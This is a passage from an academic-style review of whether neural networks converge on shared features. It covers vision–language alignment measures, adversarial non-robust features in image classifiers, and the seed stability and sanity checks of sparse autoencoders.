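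They concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. They also checked whether captions simply leave out too much. Agreement rose with caption length up to 100–250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision models. More capable language models did not close the gap either. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models fell below the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, although the trend partly continued on two measures closer to text prediction.

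Shi and colleagues reply that the fall in shared neighbours comes at least partly from the change of scale. With k fixed at 10, the nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so the score measures agreement over smaller distances. This is correct, and Koepke and colleagues had made much the same point, but it does not show that the models agree at those distances. When Shi and colleagues tested up to 16,384 pictures, the score for vision and language models again fell steeply, while the score for models that differed only in their random seed hardly changed.

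*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) had raised a different objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis. Unlike shared neighbours, CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the distances. To separate these two differences, the paper used a global measure that ignores sizes, based on the minimum spanning tree. This tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and the measure counts the links that two models' trees have in common. After correction for chance, this overlap also tended to rise with model size.

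They then reduced the weight of each shared link or neighbour according to how much its distance differed between the two models. At a strict setting, a mismatch of 10 per cent reduces the weight almost to zero, so low scores were inevitable. The upward trend also flattened, which is more informative. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

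The evidence for the global part is weaker than it looks, because the minimum spanning tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. Unless distances are tied, the tree includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by vision and language models were of this kind. They also tested whether the models' distances differ mainly by a stretch that preserves their order, like the one between networks A and C. After they allowed for scaling and shifting the squared distances, such a stretch explained almost none of the remaining difference. Vision and language models therefore differ in which things they represent as more alike.

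### Convergence without a fixed meaning

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) questions whether convergence between networks shows that their features reflect reality. It relies on what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a certain region of a network is activated by dogs and also by a horse in poor light. The network has made a mistake about the horse if the region represents dogs, but not if it represents anything that is either a dog or a badly lit horse. If a second network also groups the horse with dogs, the two arrangements will match perfectly, but we cannot tell from the match which description is right.

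Landau and Keren suggest examining how the rest of the network uses the region and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task. Harding's tests of use and misrepresentation do this. The objection does not affect the measured agreement, and Landau and Keren accept a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model but this implies nothing about reality itself.

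They also cite the correction for chance as support, but they wrongly say that Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models have more spurious correlations with the properties they might represent. The proof concerns chance similarity between two networks and does not involve any property that either might represent.

### Other reasons for agreement

Even if two networks share a feature and we know what it stands for, they may share it because they learned from similar data. Text and image data overlap, because people write captions to describe pictures, and much of the text and many of the images in large training sets come from the internet. Koepke and colleagues think this overlap is enough to explain the agreement on broad categories. Lenc and Vedaldi used two different collections, but both consisted of photographs, which share many regularities whatever they show.

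Shared architecture is another possible cause. In the correction study, all 17 vision models and all the language models were transformers. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with more varied architectures, but they did not vary architecture, data and objective one at a time, so their comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

Agreement between networks also depends on the training procedure. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to compress their inputs and reconstruct them. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs at each finite sample size met a strict standard of agreement on CKA. With weight shrinkage like Hinton's, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples onwards. In a separate experiment on image networks, they compared two training objectives that teach a network to place related pictures close together. After training on 500,000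 images, none of the 64 pairs with different objectives met the standard even for shared neighbours.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the pictures used for the comparison also affect the score. If half of them show beaches and half show forests, almost any two networks, perhaps even untrained ones, will separate the two groups because the colours are so different. A fair comparison should therefore also report the scores for untrained networks and raw pixels.

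A design that separates these causes from task structure would change them one at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What it means if the feature recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | Data, task, architecture, training procedure | It is not an accident of one run |
| Architecture or training procedure | Data, task | It is not peculiar to one kind of network |
| Regularities in the data | Task, architecture, training procedure | It does not depend on the regularities that changed |
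| Task | Data, architecture, training procedure | It may not be specific to the task |

Researchers could train one group of networks to tell huskies from wolves using photographs in which only the huskies stand on snow, and another group using photographs in which both animals appear equally often on snow and on grass. Both groups could use the animal's shape, but using the snow would help only the first. The researchers would then compare the networks on new pictures in which shape and background vary independently. If the test pictures also always paired each animal with the same background, the researchers could not tell a feature for snow from a feature for huskies.

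The researchers would need to test for shape and snow separately, with probes and interventions, because a score for the whole layer could stay high while one feature disappeared. The design can rule out only the regularities that someone thought to vary. If both collections showed every animal from the side and in daylight, the networks could share features that fail on a husky seen from above at night.

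## What happens when the training data are changed

A network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the pictures has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails in other cases of the same task. A shortcut can also be a pattern with no meaning. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) mentions backdoors, which are meaningless patterns in the images that can be enough to make a network choose a particular class.

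Some experiments on shortcuts involve cues that people cannot see. They grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified a picture of a panda as a gibbon, with 99.3 per cent confidence, after a change too small for people to notice. Adversarial examples made for one network often work on others, which may even give the same wrong answer, although researchers first expected each network to have its own weaknesses.

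### Useful features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the changes exploit predictive patterns in ordinary photographs. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a feature f gives each image x a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the worst permitted change δ to each image:

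useful: average of y·f(x) > 0

robustly useful: average of the lowest possible y·f(x + δ) > 0

For example, a feature for ear shape might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the permitted changes can shift it by at most 0.1, its worst average is 0.9. A faint texture might have an average of only 0.2 in the direction of the right class, and the same changes might shift it by 0.5. Its worst average is then −0.3, so it is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features, because it depends only on how well they predict the label.

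### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to classify ordinary photographs.

1. They trained a network in the usual way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class. In one version they chose it at random, and in another they always took the next class on a fixed list, so that every cat became a "deer", for instance.
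3. They changed the image very slightly, so that the network assigned it to the target class.
4. They labelled the changed image with the target class. To a person, it still looked like a cat, with the wrong label.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the right labels.

They repeated the experiment with photographs from ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and fish. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

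| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and obtained 62.0 per cent with random targets and 33.4 per cent with the next class. Guessing would give 10 per cent. The networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained also scored 55 and 44 per cent on a newer test set, so their success was not limited to the original one.

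The version with the next class as the target is a controlled test of shortcut learning. A network can predict the training labels in two ways. It can identify the visible object and answer with the next class, or it can use the invisible pattern from the attack. The first method gives the wrong answer on every ordinary photograph, so the visible object, which is the cue people would use, is the misleading shortcut in this data set.

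Ilyas and colleagues measured how often the new network followed each cue. It gave the right class for 43.7 per cent of ordinary photographs and the next class for only 16.2 per cent. For comparison, they made the changes with a network they had trained to resist such attacks. Small changes rarely alter this network's answers, so the changes made with it added no strong invisible cue. A new network trained on those images gave the right class for 5.8 per cent of the photographs and the next class for 65.5 per cent. The same kind of network can therefore learn either rule, depending on which cues the data contain.

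### Did the first network leak its knowledge?

The first network, which had learned from correct labels, helped to make the new training data. Commentators suggested two ways this might explain the results.

Gabriel Goh pointed out that the changes might also carry a little of the visible features. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which the attack can shift by 0.1. If the targets are random, the feature is unrelated to them at first, but the attack moves it by 0.1 towards each target, which creates a small correlation that a network could learn from. This may explain why random targets gave an accuracy of 25.2 per cent even when Ilyas and colleagues made the changes with the attack-resistant network.

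But this leakage can't explain the other version of the experiment. When every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the feature starts at −1 in the direction of the new label and the attack only raises it to −0.9, so a network that relied on this feature would learn to label cats as dogs.

Eric Wallace objected more generally that the experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns from labels that another produced. The images may look mislabelled, but their labels match the first network's predictions, and that network was accurate. In his own experiments, networks also learned from images that earlier networks had mislabelled without any adversarial changes to the images, including one that learned to recognise handwritten digits from pictures of clothing.

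Engstrom and colleagues replied that the second network can't simply have copied the first one's weights, since the experiment also works when the two have different architectures. The second network must have learned features that work on ordinary photographs, or it would have failed the test. In Wallace's experiments, for example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs might label a horse on grass as a frog. A second network could learn the association from this mistake and use it to recognise real frogs.

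They also cited an experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, who changed images in ways that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. The labels still agreed with the first network's answers, but training on these images did not produce a good classifier. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new networks scored 11.3 per cent with random targets and 7.8 per cent with the next class as the target, about as good as guessing. To produce a good classifier, the changes must therefore contain something that other networks respond to, even when the labels agree with an accurate network's answers.

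This is a good answer to the claim that leakage alone explains the result, but part of Wallace's point still holds. The first network chose which patterns to put into the changed images, so the experiment does not show that the second would have found them by itself. Evidence for that comes from attacks on networks trained on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the changed images that had the next class as their target. The better an architecture then did on ordinary photographs, the more often the first network's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of the same architecture. This suggests that different architectures learn some of the same non-robust features from ordinary photographs, but to different degrees.

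### Training on images without the non-robust features

In their other main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data.

1. They trained a network to resist attacks by repeatedly making the worst small changes to its training images and training it to give the right answer anyway.
2. For each original image, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until the activations of the resistant network's last hidden layer were close to those for the original.
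3. They gave the adjusted image the original's label.
4. They trained a new network on the adjusted images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The adjusted image should contain the features that the resistant network uses for the original. Its other features come mostly from the randomly chosen image, so they should not help predict the label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the steps with an ordinary network instead of the resistant one. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

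| Training | No attack | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, training against attacks | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images adjusted with the resistant network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images adjusted with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a much more resistant network when only the data were changed. The control shows that the adjustment itself was not responsible. The features a network learns therefore depend partly on the data, although Engstrom and colleagues say they did not claim that the data are the only cause. Some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures.

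Crawford and colleagues investigated why the new network was still much weaker than the resistant one. They used a different kind of attack, which limits how much each pixel can change. With a limit of 8/255, accuracy was 61.6 per cent for their resistant network but only 2.0 per cent for a network trained on the adjusted images. To test whether the attacks exploited "adversarial bugs", weaknesses peculiar to one set of weights, they showed the attacked images to four more networks trained in the same way from different seeds. They scored each attack on a scale where 0 means that it leaves the other networks' answers unchanged, and 1 means that it changes them as much as replacing the image with one from the target class. Only 9.6 per cent of the successful attacks scored below 0.1.

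They concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged, even though the procedure was meant to remove them. For further evidence, they used the new network to adjust another set of images. The adjusted images looked more like those made with an ordinary network than with a resistant one. Crawford and colleagues infer that a network's features depend on how it processes its input as well as on the data.

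However, the adjusted images may still have contained the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not ensure the features they wanted to remove had become useless. Crawford and colleagues themselves cite evidence that robust features can be combinations of many useful non-robust ones. In that case, nobody can remove the non-robust features and keep the robust ones, and a new network may learn the non-robust features without combining them.

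### Changing how the network learns

Li and colleagues doubted that a feature should be called useful if it helps with only one kind of training. They made robust and non-robust versions of images by the same adjustment procedure, using networks trained with labels. They then trained new networks on each version in four ways. One used labels, and the other three used no labels but trained the network to match altered copies of the same picture, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They trained a linear probe to predict the class from each network's activations, and divided the probe's accuracy by the accuracy for unaltered images.

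On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four results was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust version. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for networks trained by one method hardly fooled networks trained by another. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method and "not really useful".

This shows that the features are less widely useful than features people can see, but the comparison favours visible features. In the non-robust version, the invisible pattern matches the label and the visible picture does not. A network trained to fill in hidden patches gains much more from learning about the visible picture, and without labels, the faint pattern's link to a class gives it little benefit. The poor results may therefore reflect these methods' failure to learn the pattern rather than its absence from ordinary photographs.

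### Green, grue and features without names

Buckner relates these findings to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two statements imply different colors for emeralds after t. We can't reject "grue" on the grounds that its definition mentions a time, because someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t or green after it) would define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded, rather pessimistically, that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

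Two rules also fit the training images labelled with the next class: "answer with the class after the visible one" and "answer according to the invisible pattern". Only testing the network on new photographs shows which rule it has learned. The Dreyfus brothers made the same point when they said that an unexpected answer may follow a different definition of the type.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman that evolution has shaped our sense of which things are similar. Our ancestors survived partly because they noticed properties that were reliable guides to new cases, which gives us some reason to trust the properties that seem natural to us. But Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually abandon this inherited sense of similarity and keep whichever properties made their theories successful. Buckner therefore argues that a feature is not disqualified just because people can't perceive it. Some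 birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us, and these contrasts may explain a bird's choice of mate.

Buckner suggests that some sciences may come to depend on non-robust features. AlphaFold, a system for predicting how proteins fold, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. Other work suggests that networks may predict folding by detecting "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain of a protein. Buckner admits that comparing these fingerprints to non-robust features is speculative.

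### Signal, noise or artefact

The success on ordinary photographs shows that non-robust features are not just random noise. But Buckner warns that they may not be signal, meaning properties of the objects themselves. They might be artefacts like lens flare, which can also be good predictors. We can use the position of a flare to work out where the light is coming from, though its shape depends on the lens.

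Buckner gives the example of a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering arc that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though the arc was not part of the forest.

His mathematical example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. A signal that jumps from −1 to 1, for instance, is approximately

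(4/π)(sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …)

With five waves, the sum rises to about 1.18 just after the jump, although the signal never exceeds 1. With 125 waves, the peak is still about 1.18 but much closer to the jump. No finite number of waves removes this overshoot. It reliably marks where the jump is, but its peak overstates the signal's height by about 18 per cent.

Once people understand where an artefact comes from, they can correct for it or use it. For example, the Doppler effect makes a train's horn sound lower after the train has passed. A naive listener may think the horn has changed, but someone who knows the cause can use the drop in pitch to work out the train's speed. Whether a pattern counts as an artefact also depends on people's purposes. Lens flares are usually an unwanted side effect, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted them in his *Star Trek* film.

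Buckner proposes three ways to investigate whether a network's features are artefacts:

- Classify the features and find out which architectures and training settings produce each kind. Researchers did this for the checkerboard patterns in computer-generated images, which they traced to the spacing of an operation in the network.
- Look for the same feature with many different methods, the triangulation that Wimsatt described. But until researchers know which settings cause which artefacts, they don't know what to vary.
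- Intervene on the feature. Medicine that stops the aura changes nothing in the forest, whereas changing a protein's fingerprint might change how it folds.

By these standards, non-robust features could still be artefacts. Crawford and colleagues treat agreement between seeds as a sign that an attack uses features of the data. But their networks had the same architecture and training, so an artefact of either one would also appear across seeds. The results with different architectures are better evidence, though image classifiers have much in common.

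Non-robust features are poor candidates for task structure, even if they are signal. If the task is to name what people see in a picture, the altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, but the feature points to the wrong answer. Such a feature therefore fails, by definition, somewhere in the task's domain. Limiting the task to unaltered photographs would avoid this conclusion, but it would also change the task.

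### Further training of the same network

These experiments train new networks from random weights. The Dreyfus prediction is about a network that already has features and then learns something more. What it learns must also be true, which rules out labels such as "deer" for a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues did observe a change within a single training run. When they made the mislabelled images with the attack-resistant network, the new network's accuracy on ordinary photographs declined as training continued. The new network may have started with features that also worked on ordinary photographs and later relied more on the false labels. But we can't tell from the falling accuracy whether the hidden features changed or only the weights that lead from them to the answer.

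To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the hidden layer at several checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) or before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data). With Hinton's network, they could train a probe to predict the original people's generations from the hidden layer, train the network on the facts about a third family, and then train a second probe to make the same predictions.

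| Probe from before | Probe trained afterwards | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Still works | Works | The feature persists |
| Fails | Works | The information remains, but its direction has shifted |
| Fails | Fails | The feature is gone, or the probe is too simple to find it |

A shift of direction would only weakly support the Dreyfus brothers, because later layers might have adjusted to the shift and still use generation as before. An intervention could test whether they do.

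Counting the features that appear or disappear across a whole layer requires a tool such as a sparse autoencoder, which can itself produce apparent changes. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the network before fine-tuning has 1,000 latents, another trained afterwards also has 1,000, and 600 of them match. Fine-tuning seems to have changed 40 per cent of the features. But if two autoencoders trained on the unchanged network with different seeds also share only 620 latents, the tool could account for almost all of the apparent change.

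## Testing the tools that extract features

If a feature disappears when researchers change only the analysis tool, a change in the network can't be the cause. Either the feature was an artefact of the original tool, or the new tool describes the same activity with different features. Most tests of this kind concern sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to extract long lists of features from language models.

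### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Single units in language models often respond to several unrelated properties. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more properties than it has units. Each property has its own direction in activation space, which works because only a few properties are present at a time. For example, a layer with two units could use three directions, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for French text, (−0.5, 0.87) for legal text and (−0.5, −0.87) for computer code. The first unit then responds to all three properties, so no single property describes it.

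A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. From a list of activations h, it calculates the activity z of each latent and then rebuilds the activations from the latents:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent and has a length of 1. In the original version, training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σᵢ zᵢ

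averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty that pushes most latents towards 0. A common alternative, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input.

Suppose that an autoencoder has exactly the three directions above, as both encoder weights and decoder directions, with no biases and α = 0.1.

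| Text | h | z | ĥ | Squared error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French poem | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.2 |
| French contract | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 | 0.1 |

The latents have exactly the right activity for the poem. The contract is the sum of the French and legal directions, which interfere, so each latent is only half as active as it should be. Superposition therefore works best for properties that rarely occur together.

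The contract also shows how an autoencoder's loss can favor the wrong answer. A single latent for "French legal text", pointing along (0.5, 0.87), would reconstruct the contract exactly, with a total loss of 0.1 instead of 0.35. If the training text contains many French contracts, the autoencoder may use a latent for the combination, even though the network in this example has no separate direction for it.

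### The same network with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. A latent counted as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction were both matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, which is much smaller than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to right angles.

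Two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent. Training more autoencoders only slowly increased the share of latents that had a match. Among nine trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of one autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

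Some of the unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on a test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up activation space but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

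Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders overlapped less when they had more latents or a larger k, and more when they were trained for longer. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. About 52 per cent of the latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. This is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but these autoencoders had fewer latents and a match required only a similar decoder direction.

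Autoencoders with the activity penalty did better still. With about the same number of active latents, 81 per cent were stable and only 0.3 per cent unstable. But they reproduced 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents matter by removing latents from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Stable latents are active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to simpler things. The word "substring" appeared in the automatic explanations for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones.

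A researcher who keeps only the stable latents should therefore lose little of the autoencoder's average performance. This is more reassuring for common properties than for rare ones, because a latent that matters greatly in one text out of a million hardly affects the average.

### Shared regions and crowded neighbourhoods

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different descriptions of the same region of activation space. For example, the months form a circle in a language model's activations. One autoencoder might learn latents that point to January, May and September, and another might learn March, July and November. Either set can produce every month, because each point on the circle is a weighted sum of at most two of the three directions. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts in the other set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none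 of the latents would match in the seed test.

A test of this mechanism used artificial activations with known directions. Eighty of the directions were spread over a 32-dimensional space, and another 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds nearly always found the 80 spread-out directions, but a latent for one of the 20 in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

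Gerasimov and colleagues compared the regions that the unstable latents occupy in GPT-2. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable latents accounted for those of a second run almost as well as for those of the first. However, the effective dimension of these sets was about 60 per cent of the whole layer's, and sharing so large a region is much weaker agreement than sharing a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises in this way.

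Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability that are visible in a single run. They defined a latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowded latents were more stable, although the researchers had expected them to be less so because a crowded region leaves more freedom to arrange the directions. In Pythia 70M, a stable latent is more crowded than an unstable one about 82 per cent of the time. Ranking latents by how often they are active places the stable one higher only 61 per cent of the time, and a combination of six such statistics does so 87 per cent of the time.

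Lim and colleagues found that a stable latent and its best match in the other run were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. This makes it more likely that crowded regions contain properties that the autoencoder finds on every run. If latents matched only because they were crowded together, a latent would often lie between two neighbours in the other run and share its activity with both. In the months example, another run can easily place its latents in the gaps when there are three on the circle, but twelve leave no large gaps, so every latent will have a close neighbour in the other run by default. Crowding is still only a predictor of stability, because nobody has changed it to see whether stability follows. All the runs also received their data in the same order, which probably made them easier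 to match.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

Two latents can point the same way and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared their effects. He took networks that process images, removed one latent's contribution from a layer, and recorded the change δ in the network's output. He then restored the layer, removed the contribution of the matching latent from an autoencoder with another seed, and recorded the change δ′. The pair passed if

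Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

where the sums run over a set of images. A second change in the same direction as the first but half its size would just pass.

| Network and layer | All pairs that pass | Pairs with close directions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

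"Close" here means a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions. Every pair that passed was close, but at layer 6 of DINOv2 about two in five close pairs failed. A seed test that compares only directions therefore overstates how often two autoencoders have found the same working part. No pair passed when Li matched latents with an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, or when he shuffled the matches, so the successes are not due to chance.

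Li also tested whether several latents together could reproduce the effect of one. For each latent, he fitted a weighted sum of the contributions of all the latents in the other autoencoder. Among the latents without a close match, this reproduced the effect of at most 11 in any setting. So two autoencoders that cover the same region of activation space don't necessarily contain the same features in different mixtures. The result comes from image networks and from autoencoders with the activity penalty, so it does not directly contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' account of GPT-2. But only a fifth of the pairs at layer 6 were close, so the penalty does not guarantee agreement.

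### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

Researchers often score an autoencoder by whether people or language models can explain its latents. If this score measures what a network has learned, it should be low for an autoencoder trained on a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

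1. They trained autoencoders on the activations of the ordinary models and of versions with random weights.
2. A language model read texts that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it.
3. The language model then saw other texts with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent.

In many settings, the scores for the random networks were close to those for the trained ones. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave every token a new random input vector each time it occurred.

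The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still receive the same vector for every occurrence of a token such as "the". An autoencoder can therefore find a latent for "the", and that latent is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, while latents in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Training had therefore changed the latents in a way that the explanation scores did not show.

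Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders have found something in a trained network. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models. They cite earlier work in which such scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and a study of chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

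Seed stability distinguishes trained networks from random ones more convincingly than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, but explanations of the latents could still score highly.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the autoencoder random instead. They fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values in one baseline and the encoder weights in another. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity to the starting values at 0.8 or more. If the usual tests detect whether an autoencoder has learned a meaningful list of features, an ordinary autoencoder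 should easily beat all three baselines.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic explanations | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from individual latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline autoencoders, which were held near their random start, reconstruct less accurately than ordinary ones. The unexplained share rises from 0.15 to 0.21, which is 40 per cent more error, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines match ordinary autoencoders is too strong for reconstruction. On the other three tests the differences are small, and a researcher could not tell from those scores alone which autoencoder was the baseline.

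A defender of autoencoders can object that calling the soft-frozen baseline "random" is misleading. If a direction has a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 64 per cent of its squared length lies along the old direction, and training could freely set the other 36 per cent. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, could learn without restriction. A latent could therefore become active for a real property while pointing largely in an arbitrary direction. This may explain why the baseline scores so well, but it also confirms the criticism, because the scores are then weak evidence that the directions are right.

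Agreement between seeds is better evidence. The random starts are drawn independently, so when most runs on GPT-2 arrive at the same direction, the agreement must come from training. The same is true of Li's matched latents, which reproduced one another's effects far more often than latents with random directions did.

### Atoms and their frequency

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the instability is compatible with a fixed set of true features. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a large list, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for the atoms to be recovered from the activation. They prove that if the inputs combine the atoms in enough ways, any shorter list that also describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. In the contract example, an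 autoencoder with a latent for "French legal text" but none for "French" would have trouble representing a French poem.

Their main result concerns autoencoders too small to hold every atom. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of the probabilities of all atoms after the m most frequent. An autoencoder with m latents recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

where C is a constant, provided that its error is within a fixed factor of the lowest possible and the number of active latents is right. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the frequent atoms and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the atoms falls with the square of their rank, an autoencoder with four times as many latents is guaranteed only about twice as many atoms, although Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations.

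They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and found that about 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent autoencoders had a close match in every larger autoencoder. This is good evidence against the common view that larger autoencoders just split broad features into narrower ones. If the additional latents represent rarer properties, the result also fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that overlap between autoencoders trained from different random seeds falls as the number of latents grows.

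Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial activations shows where the theory may fail in practice. They built the activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the same number of latents. When some directions were much more frequent than others, the autoencoders recovered mainly the frequent ones, as the theory predicts. But three of the four types of autoencoder found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, even though they reconstructed 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, found 43 per cent of the directions.

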